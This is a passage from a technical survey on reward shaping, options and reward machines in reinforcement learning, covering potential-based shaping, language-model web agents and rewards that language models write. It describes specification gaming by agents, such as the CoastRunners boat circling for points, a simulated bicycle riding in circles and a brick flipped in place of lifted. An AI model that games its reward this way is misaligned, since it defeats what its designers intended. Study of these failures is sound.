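Suppose the designer wants the robot to learn this faster and sets a potential by hand. The potential is 2 in the starting cell and rises to 4 at the upper door and 8 at the lower door. The lower door has the larger value because earlier robots mostly used it.

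| Exit values (upper, lower) | Potential at the doors (upper, lower) | Reward via upper door | Reward via lower door | Door chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −6 | No shaping | −7 | −9 | Upper |
| −2, −6 | 4, 8 | −7 + 4 − 2 = −5 | −9 + 8 − 2 = −3 | Lower |
| −2, −6 | 0, 0 | −7 − 2 = −9 | −9 − 2 = −11 | Upper |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −5 − 2 = −7 | −3 − 2 = −5 | Lower |

In the second row, the potential acts as an additional exit value, and its gap of 4 in favour of the lower door outweighs the correct gap of 2 between the routes. In the third row, the designer sets the potential to zero at both doors. On the way to the lower door, the robot might pass through cells with potentials of 4 and 6, so its three moves earn 2, 2 and −6 in extra reward. The last move cancels the gains from the first two, and the robot goes back to its original preference.

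The last row has the same harmless potential but equal exit values, which were the designer's mistake in the original maze. The robot takes the lower door, as it did without shaping, because a potential that is zero at the endings preserves the best policy for the subtask as written, even if that policy is bad for the main task. A designer could correct this by leaving potentials of −2 and −6 at the doors, but writing those numbers as exit values is clearer.

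In subtasks like those in search and rescue, distance is the only reward, so it both defines the goal and guides the agent towards it. If the designer turned that distance into a potential and set it to zero at every ending, every policy would earn exactly −Φ(s₀), and the option would have nothing to learn. The designer has to define the goal separately, because potential-based shaping can only guide the agent towards it.

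### How shaping helps if the total stays the same

Shaping lets the agent find out earlier that it is doing well. Wiewiora (2003) proved that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. Shaping is useful when the estimates are stored in a neural network, because a designer can't easily set their initial values directly.

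The ideal potential is the value function. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, points out that every state then has a value of zero under the shaped reward, so the agent has little left to learn. A designer who knew the value function wouldn't need to train the agent, but a rough estimate is often easy to write. In one of the original grid experiments, each step gave a reward of −1 and moves succeeded 80% of the time, so the researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

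In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential there was

Φ(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is a guess at how many steps the task takes. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Someone who knows the order of the subtasks and roughly how long they take can write this without knowing any routes.

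The benefit is less certain on harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two kinds of progress reward on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. Potential-based rewards barely sped up learning, but they were much less sensitive to the weight the designer gave them, which helps because designers usually have to guess the weight. Most successful robotics work still uses direct progress rewards, which carry no guarantee.

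Progress can also depend on what the agent has already seen. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a "noisy TV", a screen that changes at random and so always looks new. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends potentials to the agent's whole training history, such as the number of different states it has visited since training began. The paper proves that if such a potential never falls and has an upper limit, the agent can't settle on a policy that earns the shaped reward at the expense of the real one. Once the count stops rising, it affects every policy equally.

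### Dividing a potential among options

Suppose one option runs for K steps and then hands over to another, which runs for L steps. The first earns γᴷΦ(s_K) − Φ(s₀) in extra reward. The second starts in s_K, and its extra reward, discounted back to the start of the first, is γᴷ(γᴸΦ(s_{K+L}) − Φ(s_K)). The two s_K terms cancel in the total, so the potential at the handover has no effect on an agent that learns from the whole sequence. But an option that learns only from its own part is rewarded for ending in a state with high potential, so it may hand over in a state that is a poor start for the next option.

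*A New Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Robotic Tasks* (Daga, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, presents a potential-based reward designed for options. Daga divides the reward among the subtasks so that each option specialises while the agent still has an incentive to complete the whole task. The agent simultaneously learns the options' policies and when to switch between them.

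Daga's method also uses the expert's knowledge of the task's sequence by arranging the options in a chain, which makes switching between them easier to learn. The expert can give each subtask default actions, which leaves the agent less to learn within it. Daga demonstrated the method on simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects and open a door. Because these tasks are naturally sequential, the results provide little evidence about subtasks that an agent might need in a different order each time.

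### The bicycle, the brick and the boat

Three well-known failures show what happens when a progress reward is wrong. None of the agents used options, but a designer could have written any of their rewards for a subtask.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was driving towards the goal.

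Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Every move has a penalty of 1, moves towards the goal earn a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that doesn't discount future rewards can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth forever. A potential that rises by 3 with each position would have prevented this. The move back would earn −1 − 3 = −4, so the pair would earn −2, the penalty for two moves. A potential would also have removed the bonus for riding the bicycle in circles, because a circle ends where it began and the changes in potential add up to zero.

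The brick comes from Popov and colleagues' stacking task. They based the grasping reward on the brick's height, since a brick 3 cm above the table has to be in the gripper. In one version they measured it from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Flipping it presumably raised that point while the brick stayed on the table.

A potential would have helped only if the grasping reward was meant to guide the agent toward stacking. In that case, the agent would lose the extra 0.25 from the flip by the end of the episode, so stacking the bricks would still be the best policy, although the agent might waste a lot of early training on flipping. If the option's goal is to grasp the brick, the reward measures that goal incorrectly. Shaping would preserve the mistake, so the designer would have to measure the right point.

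Another failure in the same experiments makes a clearer case for potentials. Some agents picked up the brick and never stacked it. They earned 0.25 for every step they held it, but this reward stopped when the arm let go, before the reward for stacking began. With a potential, they would earn the 0.25 once, for picking up the brick, and nothing for continuing to hold it.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% higher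 than human players.

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a progress reward that was not potential-based. On that reading, a reward for finishing plus a potential based on the boat's position on the course would have prevented the circling, since each lap of the lagoon returns the boat to the same position. But OpenAI's agent had no separate reward for finishing; its main-task reward was the score. Adding a potential to the score would have left circling as the best policy, so the researchers first had to specify finishing the race as the aim.

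Popov and colleagues also trained agents without progress rewards. They started training episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent sometimes began with the brick nearly in place. Rewarded only for success, every agent learned the full task within 1 million steps. This method avoids the errors above, but it requires a person or program that can already get at least partway through the task.

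### Milestones for agents built on language models

Language-model agents that work on websites face the same shortage of reward, since they may take many steps before anything shows whether the task succeeded. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) examined failures on 812 web tasks. For several models, in 42% to 49% of failures the agent got stuck midway and repeated actions without making progress.

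Their method, MiRA, gives the agent a reward for progress through milestones:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and the starting page and writes a list of subgoals. It sees two worked examples for each type of website.
2. The same model checks recorded attempts and marks when each subgoal was achieved.
3. Successful attempts receive a progress label at every step, which rises evenly from one subgoal to the next. The last stretch runs to the end of the attempt. In one example with three subgoals, the agent completes the second at step 4 and the third at step 6, and finishes at step 9. The label rises from about 0.67 at step 4 to 1 at step 9, so it is only 0.8 when the third subgoal is complete.
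4. A second network, the potential critic, learns to predict these labels.
5. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns the final reward plus α[P(s′) − P(s)], where P is the predicted progress and α is a weight.

Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters completed 6.4% of the tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark before training with MiRA and 43.0% after. Much of that gain could come from reinforcement learning in general, so WebRL, an earlier system whose rewards depend on the final outcome, is a more informative comparison. WebRL completed 38.8%. The 4.2-point gap still doesn't isolate the effect of the milestones, because the two systems differ in other ways.

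MiRA resembles potential-based shaping, but Wang and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't apply. They leave out the γ in front of P(s′), and they use only final outcomes to train the critic that estimates success. Omitting the γ lets an agent earn a small net reward without making net progress. With a discount of 0.9, for example, an agent whose predicted progress rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and falls back on the next step earns 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.03 before weighting. Wang and colleagues chose a moderate α by experiment and found that larger weights lowered the success rate. The agent may have begun to pursue milestones at the expense of the task, but a larger weight could also do harm by amplifying errors in the predicted progress.

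Such a conflict is possible with these milestones. In a test, 21% of the attempts that completed every milestone still failed. Only 60% of the successful attempts had completed every milestone, because an agent can take another valid route or miss something the checker required. The number of completed milestones was still a good guide to success. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it ranked the successful one higher about 84% of the time.

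A designer can avoid some of these errors by taking milestones from the environment instead of a language model's judgement. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a milestone is an observable change, such as picking up or heating an object in a simulated household, or reaching a page closer to the right product in a simulated shop. The training method divides each attempt at these points and shapes the rewards within each segment. Observable changes are harder to misjudge, but an agent can repeat them to collect more reward. If a designer rewarded every pickup, the agent could keep putting the object down and picking it up again, much as the bicycle kept turning back towards its goal.

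*HIPIF* (2026) describes a more cautious design that gives no reward for progress. The agent proposes its own subgoals, and fixed rules subtract points only when feedback from the environment clearly shows an error. One penalty applies to subgoals that don't fit the current situation and another to mistakes in carrying them out. The stated reasons are to save computation and reduce the risk that the agent exploits the intermediate reward. An agent can't gain by repeating something that only loses points, though it might learn to propose easy subgoals that rarely go wrong. Penalties also give it less guidance than milestones do, because an agent that avoids every obvious error may still be no closer to finishing.

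## Turning an expert's knowledge into subtask rewards by hand

Exit values, costs and milestones all require facts about the task that somebody has to supply. The argument for getting them from a human expert runs roughly as follows:

1. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained agent learns almost nothing about which intermediate states matter. An expert can name them at once: the robot needs the key before it can open the door.
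2. Some shortcuts are unacceptable even though they complete the task. A reward for completion is the same either way, so practice alone won't teach the agent to avoid them.
3. The expert knows what each subtask is for, and so which of its endings are useful.
4. Somebody has to program the reward anyway. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that agents can't perceive reward in the world for themselves. A person who already knows the structure of the task may as well write it down where the agent can use it.

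The second premise is the strongest. The first and third are mostly about speed, since an agent with enough experience can learn that a key matters or what an ending is worth, as Cao and Ray's agent did with its exit values. But more experience doesn't reveal a requirement that the reward leaves out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

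### A reward machine for fetching coffee

Toro Icarte and colleagues use an office grid as their running example. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee station, delivers it by stepping into the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to deliver a coffee without breaking anything.

The expert describes this task with a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that tracks how far the task has got and gives out the reward. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) shows how to write one compactly as a list of edges, each with a starting state, a next state, a condition and a reward. For the coffee task, the list is short:

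| Machine state | Next state | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Has coffee | At a coffee station, no decoration broken | 0 |
| No coffee yet | End | Decoration broken | 0 |
| Has coffee | End | At the office, no decoration broken | 1 |
| Has coffee | End | Decoration broken | 0 |

If no condition holds, the machine stays in its current state. After every step, a *labelling function* identifies which of these events have just happened and passes them to the machine.

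The reward no longer depends on the grid square alone, because the agent gets 1 for reaching the office with coffee and nothing for reaching it without coffee. But it is still an ordinary reward on pairs of grid state and machine state. Adding the current and previous options to the state has the same effect in Qian and colleagues' examples. A reward machine can store information about more than one previous option, but it has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit.

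Experts can also write requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this more concise and intuitive, because the expert states the goal without having to work out how to reward it. The logic also covers requirements over infinite sequences, which reward machines can't express. Software can translate some formal languages into reward machines, so the expert doesn't always have to draw the machine.

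### One option for each transition

Toro Icarte and colleagues derive options from the machine automatically. Each option tries to move the machine from its current state u to a chosen next state v, and stops when the machine changes state or the episode ends. Its subtask reward at each step is

- the main-task reward + r⁺, if the step moves the machine from u to v;
- the main-task reward + r⁻, if the step moves the machine to some other state;
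- the main-task reward alone, if the machine stays in u.

The designer sets the exit values r⁺ and r⁻ once for all the options. In the grid experiments they were 1 and 0. Each option also keeps the main task's penalties, unlike the shortest-path options that crossed the grey region.

A second machine requires both coffee and mail, in either order. It produces nine options, five that change the machine's state and four that leave it unchanged. The high-level policy learns from the machine's reward and can fetch the closer item first. In the experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the options that leave the state unchanged and those for breaking decorations, since no good policy would need them.

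The weakness is that r⁺ is the same at every coffee station. Suppose one station is 4 moves from the agent and 9 from the office, while another is 6 moves from the agent and only 3 from the office. With a discount of 0.9, the coffee option earns 0.9³ = 0.73 at the nearer station and 0.9⁵ = 0.59 at the farther one, so it goes to the nearer one. The whole trip then takes 13 moves and returns 0.28, whereas going by the farther station takes 9 moves and returns 0.43. The same problem occurs in Dietterich's two-door maze, where the choice is between doors.

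### The same machine without options

The same paper offers a method with no options and no subtask rewards, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. It learns one value for every combination of grid state s, machine state u and action a:

1. The agent takes action a in s, reaches s′, and observes which events happened.
2. For every machine state u, including the ones it isn't in, it computes the reward r and the next machine state u′ that those events would have produced.
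3. For each u, it moves its estimate Q(s, u, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′.

If the agent wanders into the office without coffee, it still learns how to reach the office for when it has coffee. The options learn from each other's experience in a similar way. But CRM's estimates include everything that happens after the agent gets coffee, so it learns to prefer the station on the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM reaches the best policy for the machine's reward when the problem is small enough for a table of values and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The option-based method has no such guarantee.

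| Experiment | Options with their own rewards | CRM |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | Faster at first, then settles below the best | Solves all four optimally |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | Good quickly, but often settles below the best | Better in the end |
| Moving coloured balls, ten tasks | Faster at first, then settles below CRM | Best |
| Simulated cheetah, laps between two points | About 6 laps in 1,000 steps | 9 laps |
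| Simulated cheetah, one-way run past markers | Reaches the end in under 90 steps | 120 steps in some runs, unreliable |

In the lap task, the option for reaching a point runs at full speed until it arrives, so the cheetah overshoots before it can turn. CRM learns to brake before arriving. An ordinary learner that was given the machine's state but used neither method was still no better than random after 30 million steps. In the one-way run, each marker lies on the way to the next, so running at full speed does no harm. The options are rewarded at every marker, while CRM is rewarded only at the end.

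Both methods use the expert's machine, and both beat learners that don't exploit its structure in every experiment. The results are therefore stronger evidence for asking an expert how a task is structured than for giving each part its own reward. Separate rewards helped where the final reward was hard to reach and each subtask had one useful ending. Both methods also take more computation. On the hardest office task, ordinary learning took 2.5 seconds, CRM took 11.9 and the options method took 16.1.

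### Machines that call other machines

Large tasks need large machines, so *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one machine call another, much as a program calls a function. In the paper's crafting world, an agent makes a book by making paper and leather in either order and then visiting one more location. The book machine calls the paper and leather machines, and the machine for a book and quill calls the book machine.

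Every such hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, but the size of that machine can grow exponentially with the number of levels. Each call becomes an option, with a reward of 1 for completing the called machine. On a fairly simple task, agents learned about equally fast from handwritten hierarchies and from single machines. On the two harder tasks, they learned faster from the hierarchies because each completed call gave them a reward. As in MAXQ, the policies are only recursively optimal.

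### Planning in an expert's simplified model

An expert may find it easier to sketch a simplified world than to list the steps of a task. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, ask the expert for a small model of the environment and a mapping from the robot's real state to a state in the model. For a room with a locked door, the model might be a grid of squares with moves such as "go to the next square", "pick up the key" and "open the door". The agent then works like this:

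1. At the start of an episode, a planner finds the cheapest path to the goal in the model.
2. At each step, the agent looks up its current model state. The next state on the path becomes its subgoal.
3. One policy, shared by all subgoals, receives the real state, the subgoal and the task, and chooses an action.
4. The agent earns the task's reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus a potential-based reward. The potential is minus the cost of the remaining path.

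If a square is 6 steps from the goal in the model, its potential is −6. With a discount of 0.99, moving from there to a square 5 steps from the goal earns 6 − 4.95 = 1.05, and staying put earns 0.06. The subgoals change from one task to the next, but the expert doesn't write a reward for any of them.

The policy also keeps learning about the rest of the episode after it reaches a subgoal, which encourages it to arrive in a good position for the next one. Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that if a learner would normally find the best policy, it still does with the shaped rewards, even if the expert's model is very inaccurate. The subgoal depends only on the state and the task, so it doesn't restrict what the agent can do, and the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

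This guarantee has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Jewett and Saisubramanian present the model as a way to express preferences that the sparse reward leaves out. An expert could, for example, penalize squares beside a flower bed, and the planner would route the robot around them. But enough training would override this preference just as it overrides an expert's errors, because the best policy for the task's reward still takes the short route past the flowers. To rule that route out permanently, the expert has to change the task's reward or count the flower bed as a failure, much as the coffee machine ends the episode when a decoration breaks.

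Jewett and Saisubramanian tested the method on simulated tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as crossing a field of lava, fetching a key to open a door, and dragging one of three objects to a goal. With the grid model, their agent consistently reached the highest success rate with the least training. Shaping without subgoals did about as well in a fixed U-shaped maze but performed poorly when the layout changed between episodes. A method that trains a separate policy for each move in the model ran out of memory on the changing layouts.

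A coarser model, which recorded only rooms, doors and whether the robot was near an object, was enough for the key task. It failed in the maze and the lava field because each is a single room, so the planner could give almost no guidance. In the detailed grid, a door doesn't fill its whole square, so a simple mapping would hide which side of a locked door the robot is on, and the planner could then set it an impossible subtask. The researchers fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring square.

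### Instructions that leave something out

A reward machine defines the whole task, so the expert has to know what counts as success. Experts can't always meet this requirement, as den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines* (2022). Their knowledge may be tacit, or it may cover only part of the problem, as a chess player's knowledge of openings does. The best approach may also depend on the agent's abilities.

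Their example is a pie recipe: mix until smooth, fill the pie plate, bake until golden, then either make a topping or use one from the pantry. An *option machine* represents this as a finite-state machine that reads events, such as "golden", and outputs the names of the options the agent may use next. Following the recipe doesn't guarantee a tasty pie. A separate reward from the environment still defines the task, and the options train on that reward.

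The designer can add a small bonus, ρ, for each step of the instructions that the agent completes. Den Hengst and colleagues compared settings of ρ in two environments. The best setting was 0.1 in a crafting world, where the instructions cover the task completely, and 0 in a maze of rooms. In the maze, the agent can detect that it is in a doorway but not whether the door leads to the right room, so it can follow the instructions and still end up in the wrong place.

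They take this to indicate that designers should not use shaping rewards when instructions are incomplete. In the maze, a bonus for "go through a door" is the same for every door, so it acts as an exit value that treats right and wrong endings alike. The bonus also isn't potential-based, so nothing later cancels it out. The evidence comes from one maze and a search over settings, and a properly designed potential might do less harm. But the advice fits what happened to robots with badly chosen exit values, and a designer loses nothing by following it and starting with ρ = 0.

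The instructions helped even without a bonus. When agents learned many maze tasks together, option machines did better than every alternative, and the gain came entirely from reusing named options. Reward machines failed in this setting because they treated the incomplete instructions as the whole task.

Training options on the environment's reward also made them less specific to their own subtasks. An option earned credit if it happened to complete a later subtask too, which could do harm in a new task that didn't include that subtask. On unseen crafting tasks, agents that chose among the permitted options by estimated value scored 0.13 when the options had trained on the environment's reward and 0.74 when they had trained in isolation. Choosing by a fixed order of preference was much more robust, scoring 0.86 and 0.90 in the two cases.

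### What the expert still has to write

| Method | The expert supplies | If the expert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Events, machine states, transitions and their rewards; also r⁺ and r⁻ if the agent uses options | The agent learns the wrong task |
| Expert abstraction | A simplified model with costs, and a mapping into it from the real state | Learning slows down, or the planner sets impossible subgoals |
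| Option machine | Events, option names and when to permit each option; perhaps a bonus | The environment's reward still counts, but a bonus can favour wrong turns |

All of these methods also need code that recognises the expert's concepts in raw observations, and writing it may be the hardest part. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect event detectors and admit that this is unrealistic in many real problems. If a detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in "no coffee yet" and the agent gets no reward for delivering it. Researchers are still working on this problem, for example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

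### The expert's time

One objection is that the work grows with the number of subtasks and with every requirement on how to do them. A machine for coffee and mail in either order needs four states before the final one. By the same pattern, a machine for ten errands in any order would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say that engineering a hierarchy of machines by hand is impractical, and most of their paper is about learning one from the agent's experience.

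The methods above solve part of this problem. The expert writes the structure once, and the computer derives the rewards for all the options from it. The expert can write a short formula such as "do all ten errands", and software builds the states. A machine that other machines call can be reused, so an expert who has written machines for paper and leather needs to add only a few edges for a book. With an abstract model, a planner produces subgoals for each new task. But people still have to write the detectors, and even the system that learns its own hierarchies starts from a list of events and tasks that people chose.

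### Mistakes that a learner exploits

Someone who knows a task well may still not know what a learner will do with a reward for it. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

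Of them, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. The most common cause was ranking the states from bad to good without considering how reward adds up. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 a step, even though the ranking looks sensible.

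Booth and colleagues studied only one task, and their participants were mostly students, so the percentage may not carry over to experienced engineers. But all the participants knew the rules of the environment, and their mistakes came from turning that knowledge into numbers. Professional benchmarks have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that simulated humanoids could score highly on hand-designed rewards for walking and crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

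A reward machine makes the drinking mistake less likely, because the expert can reward the moment thirst ends instead of every step without thirst. But the expert can still put the reward on a loop the agent can repeat. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines don't solve the general problem of misdesigned rewards.

Another reply is to trust the expert's reward less. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a handwritten reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, so the agent acts cautiously in unfamiliar ones. Booth and colleagues' results fit this view, since 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Experts can also revise their rewards, as 14 robotics experts did over four rounds for simulated driving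 in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), while the researchers counted violations such as collisions and leaving the road.

### Decompositions that exclude the best policy

An expert's way of dividing a task can rule out the best way of doing it, as the coffee option does when it always visits the nearest station. Putting subtasks in an unnecessary order can do the same. The original Minecraft-like tasks required the agent to get iron before wood, even if wood was closer. Toro Icarte and colleagues allowed either order wherever the task didn't require a particular one. Unlike a plain list of subgoals, a reward machine can express this flexibility.

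CRM and the abstraction method address the problem more fully because they use the expert's structure to guide learning without limiting the final policy. But their guarantees apply only after unlimited training. With limited training, a restrictive set of options may still produce a better agent, as it did in the cheetah's one-way run. Separate option rewards are risky if it matters where or how fast a subtask ends, so a designer can use that to choose between the methods.

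### Whether the work transfers

Rewards that experts tune by trial and error may suit only the learner they used, so they may have to start again with a different one. All eight teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had used trial and error. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task under different settings of the same algorithm. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

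Knowledge about structure seems to transfer to new tasks better than tuned numbers. Jewett and Saisubramanian trained their agent on mazes with at most one dividing wall, and it solved over 90% of mazes with two or three walls without further training. After learning to deliver red and blue objects, it succeeded with green and yellow ones 60% of the time, because the grid model included the target's position. The room model failed on the new colours until the researchers added the target's position to the subgoal. Named options also transferred to new combinations of familiar steps. Reward machines are more limited. Toro Icarte and colleagues could reuse experience across the tasks they trained on, but did not know how to make a policy work with a machine it had not been trained on.

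## Generating subtask rewards from language, demonstrations or the agent's own values

Reward machines, option machines and abstract models all require a person to describe the task formally. Researchers have tried to automate more of this work. A language model can turn an ordinary sentence into reward code, an algorithm can infer a reward from demonstrations, and an agent can reward its options using its own estimates of state values. These approaches still need people, but for different things, and each can get the reward wrong differently.

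### From a sentence to a reward program

Each new requirement on how an agent behaves needs a new reward. In Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), a method from Qian and colleagues, a language model writes these rewards:

1. A person writes a prompt with a description of the task, the rough size of its reward, excerpts of the environment's code, the available options and actions, and the required behaviour.
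2. The language model writes eight candidate programs for the low-level reward. Each program takes the state, the current option and the action, and returns a number.
3. A filter discards programs that don't compile or that use variables the environment doesn't provide.
4. For each remaining program, the system trains a set of options on the program's reward plus a standard reward for completing each subtask. It keeps the set only if the options still complete their subtasks well enough.
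5. The language model writes eight programs for the high-level reward, which the system filters in the same way. It combines each one with a surviving set of options and trains a high-level policy on the main-task reward plus the new reward.
6. The system returns every combination that earns enough main-task reward.

The programs can be short. For the household robot in iTHOR, one low-level program subtracts 2 whenever the robot is within 1.5 units of the stool while fetching or delivering an egg. A high-level program for the same task adds 8 when the robot switches to a different type of item and subtracts 2 when it could have switched but didn't.

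The filters ensure that the code runs and that the agent still completes its task, but no step checks whether the agent follows the requirement.

### How the generated rewards performed

Qian and colleagues ran the procedure three times for each task, using GPT-4o to write the programs, and got 24 candidates. For comparison, they had the same model write flat rewards. They then scored the trained agents using rewards they had written by hand. In the table, a perfect score means the agent met every requirement as well as possible.

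| Task | Added reward | Average total score | Policies with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 73.80 | 0% |
| Rescue World | Flat | 85.13 | 12.50% |
| Rescue World | Hierarchical | 93.98 | 69.23% |
| iTHOR | None | 12.31 | 0% |
| iTHOR | Flat | 3.27 | 0% |
| iTHOR | Hierarchical | 37.68 | 62.50% |
| Kitchen | None | 0.75 | 0% |
| Kitchen | Flat | 0.80 | 10.00% |
| Kitchen | Hierarchical | 1.08 | 92.86% |

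The language model's hierarchical rewards came fairly close to the experts' handwritten ones in average total score, but fewer of the resulting policies had perfect scores.

In iTHOR, the generated flat rewards did more harm than good. They usually penalised the robot for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an object, so it didn't learn to avoid the stool while travelling. One flat program treats the robot's last delivery as an apple whenever any apple is in the sink. It also gives 5 points for each pickup or put-down action while an item of the other type is still on the table, whichever item the robot handles, so a robot could keep collecting points by repeating the action.

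Other flat programs show the same difficulty. In Rescue World, the state doesn't record the last delivery, so one program fills in −1 for it, with the comment "assuming function is aware of last delivery". As a result, the program's bonus for delivering the same type again presumably never applies. A program for Kitchen swaps rows and columns, so when the agent reaches up to a counter, the program checks the square to the agent's left. The hierarchical version doesn't need to check positions because it can refer directly to an option called "chop onion".

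Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online to judge the agents' behaviour, and kept the answers of the 30 who passed checks on whether they had read the requirements. Half watched videos of Rescue World and half watched Kitchen, without knowing which method had produced each agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 15 Rescue World participants rated the hierarchical agents 4.64 for overall alignment and the flat agents 3.46. The gap was larger for delivering one type at a time (4.76 against 2.42), while the ratings for avoiding hazards were similar. In Kitchen, participants rated the hierarchical agents 4.47 for chopping order and the flat agents 1.70.

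### How much of the advantage comes from the hierarchy

The scores and ratings cover only agents that completed the task. The percentages imply that 13 of the 24 hierarchical candidates in Rescue World did so, and that 9 of those had perfect scores. Counting every candidate, the success rate is 9 in 24, or about 38%. The same calculation for Kitchen gives 13 in 24, or about 54%. Discarding failures is reasonable in practice, because anyone with the main-task reward can do it. But the other four Rescue World agents also completed the task, and a user without handwritten scoring rewards would have to watch all 13 to find those four.

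The prompts also differed. In Rescue World and iTHOR, the hierarchical version gave the language model each requirement separately and had it write a program for each. The flat version combined the requirements and had it write one program. Some of the hierarchical version's advantage may therefore come from splitting the programming into easier tasks. This can't explain the result in Kitchen, where both prompts described the chopping order in the same words and called for a single program.

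A useful further comparison would be to record the last delivery in the state for Rescue World and iTHOR, and then measure how well the language model writes flat rewards.

A model newer than GPT-4o would probably make fewer coding mistakes, which could narrow the gap in Kitchen. It still couldn't recover a delivery history that the state doesn't contain, so the order-related gap in the other two tasks should remain. All three tasks were simulations, where a program can read the exact position of every object. A reward program for a real kitchen would need detectors to supply this information.

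People still defined the options, the completion rewards, the main-task reward and the requirements, and copied definitions from the environment's code into the prompts. While testing handwritten rewards in iTHOR, the researchers had found that the rule about alternating items was very sensitive to the size of its bonus, so they added the typical length of an option to the prompt. In Kitchen, they supplied the options' policies and some demonstrations of the task.

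The requirements were also written to prevent problems. The Kitchen requirement, for example, includes an instruction not to chop ingredients that are already chopped, and one high-level program enforces it with a penalty of 1. Without that instruction, an agent might have chopped tomatoes and onions in turn to keep collecting a bonus of 0.5. The study's participants judged behaviour against these carefully written requirements rather than their own, so the ratings don't show how L2HR would handle a request from an ordinary user.

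### Why a demonstration fits many rewards

Some experts find it easier to perform a task than to describe it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of the expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

Inferring rewards from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose an expert in the two-room maze stands five moves from the upper door and three from the lower one, and leaves by the upper door. At −1 per move, the upper door must be worth at least 2 more than the lower. Exit values of −2 and −6 for the upper and lower doors fit this choice, but so do 0 and −100. If the expert takes the lower door from another cell, one move from it and nine from the upper, the upper door can be worth at most 8 more than the lower.

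The correct gap is 4, but a learner that inferred a gap of 7 would reproduce both demonstrations. It would then wrongly choose the upper door in a cell where that door is six moves farther away, although the lower one is better by 2 points. More demonstrations narrow the range only if they include situations where the candidate rewards lead to different choices.

Other ambiguities remain no matter how many demonstrations there are. Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. An algorithm therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

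### Recovering a reward for each option

Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that penalises departures from the expert's behaviour most sharply. Their method starts with demonstrations in which each step is labelled with an option, and with a policy and a stopping rule for every option:

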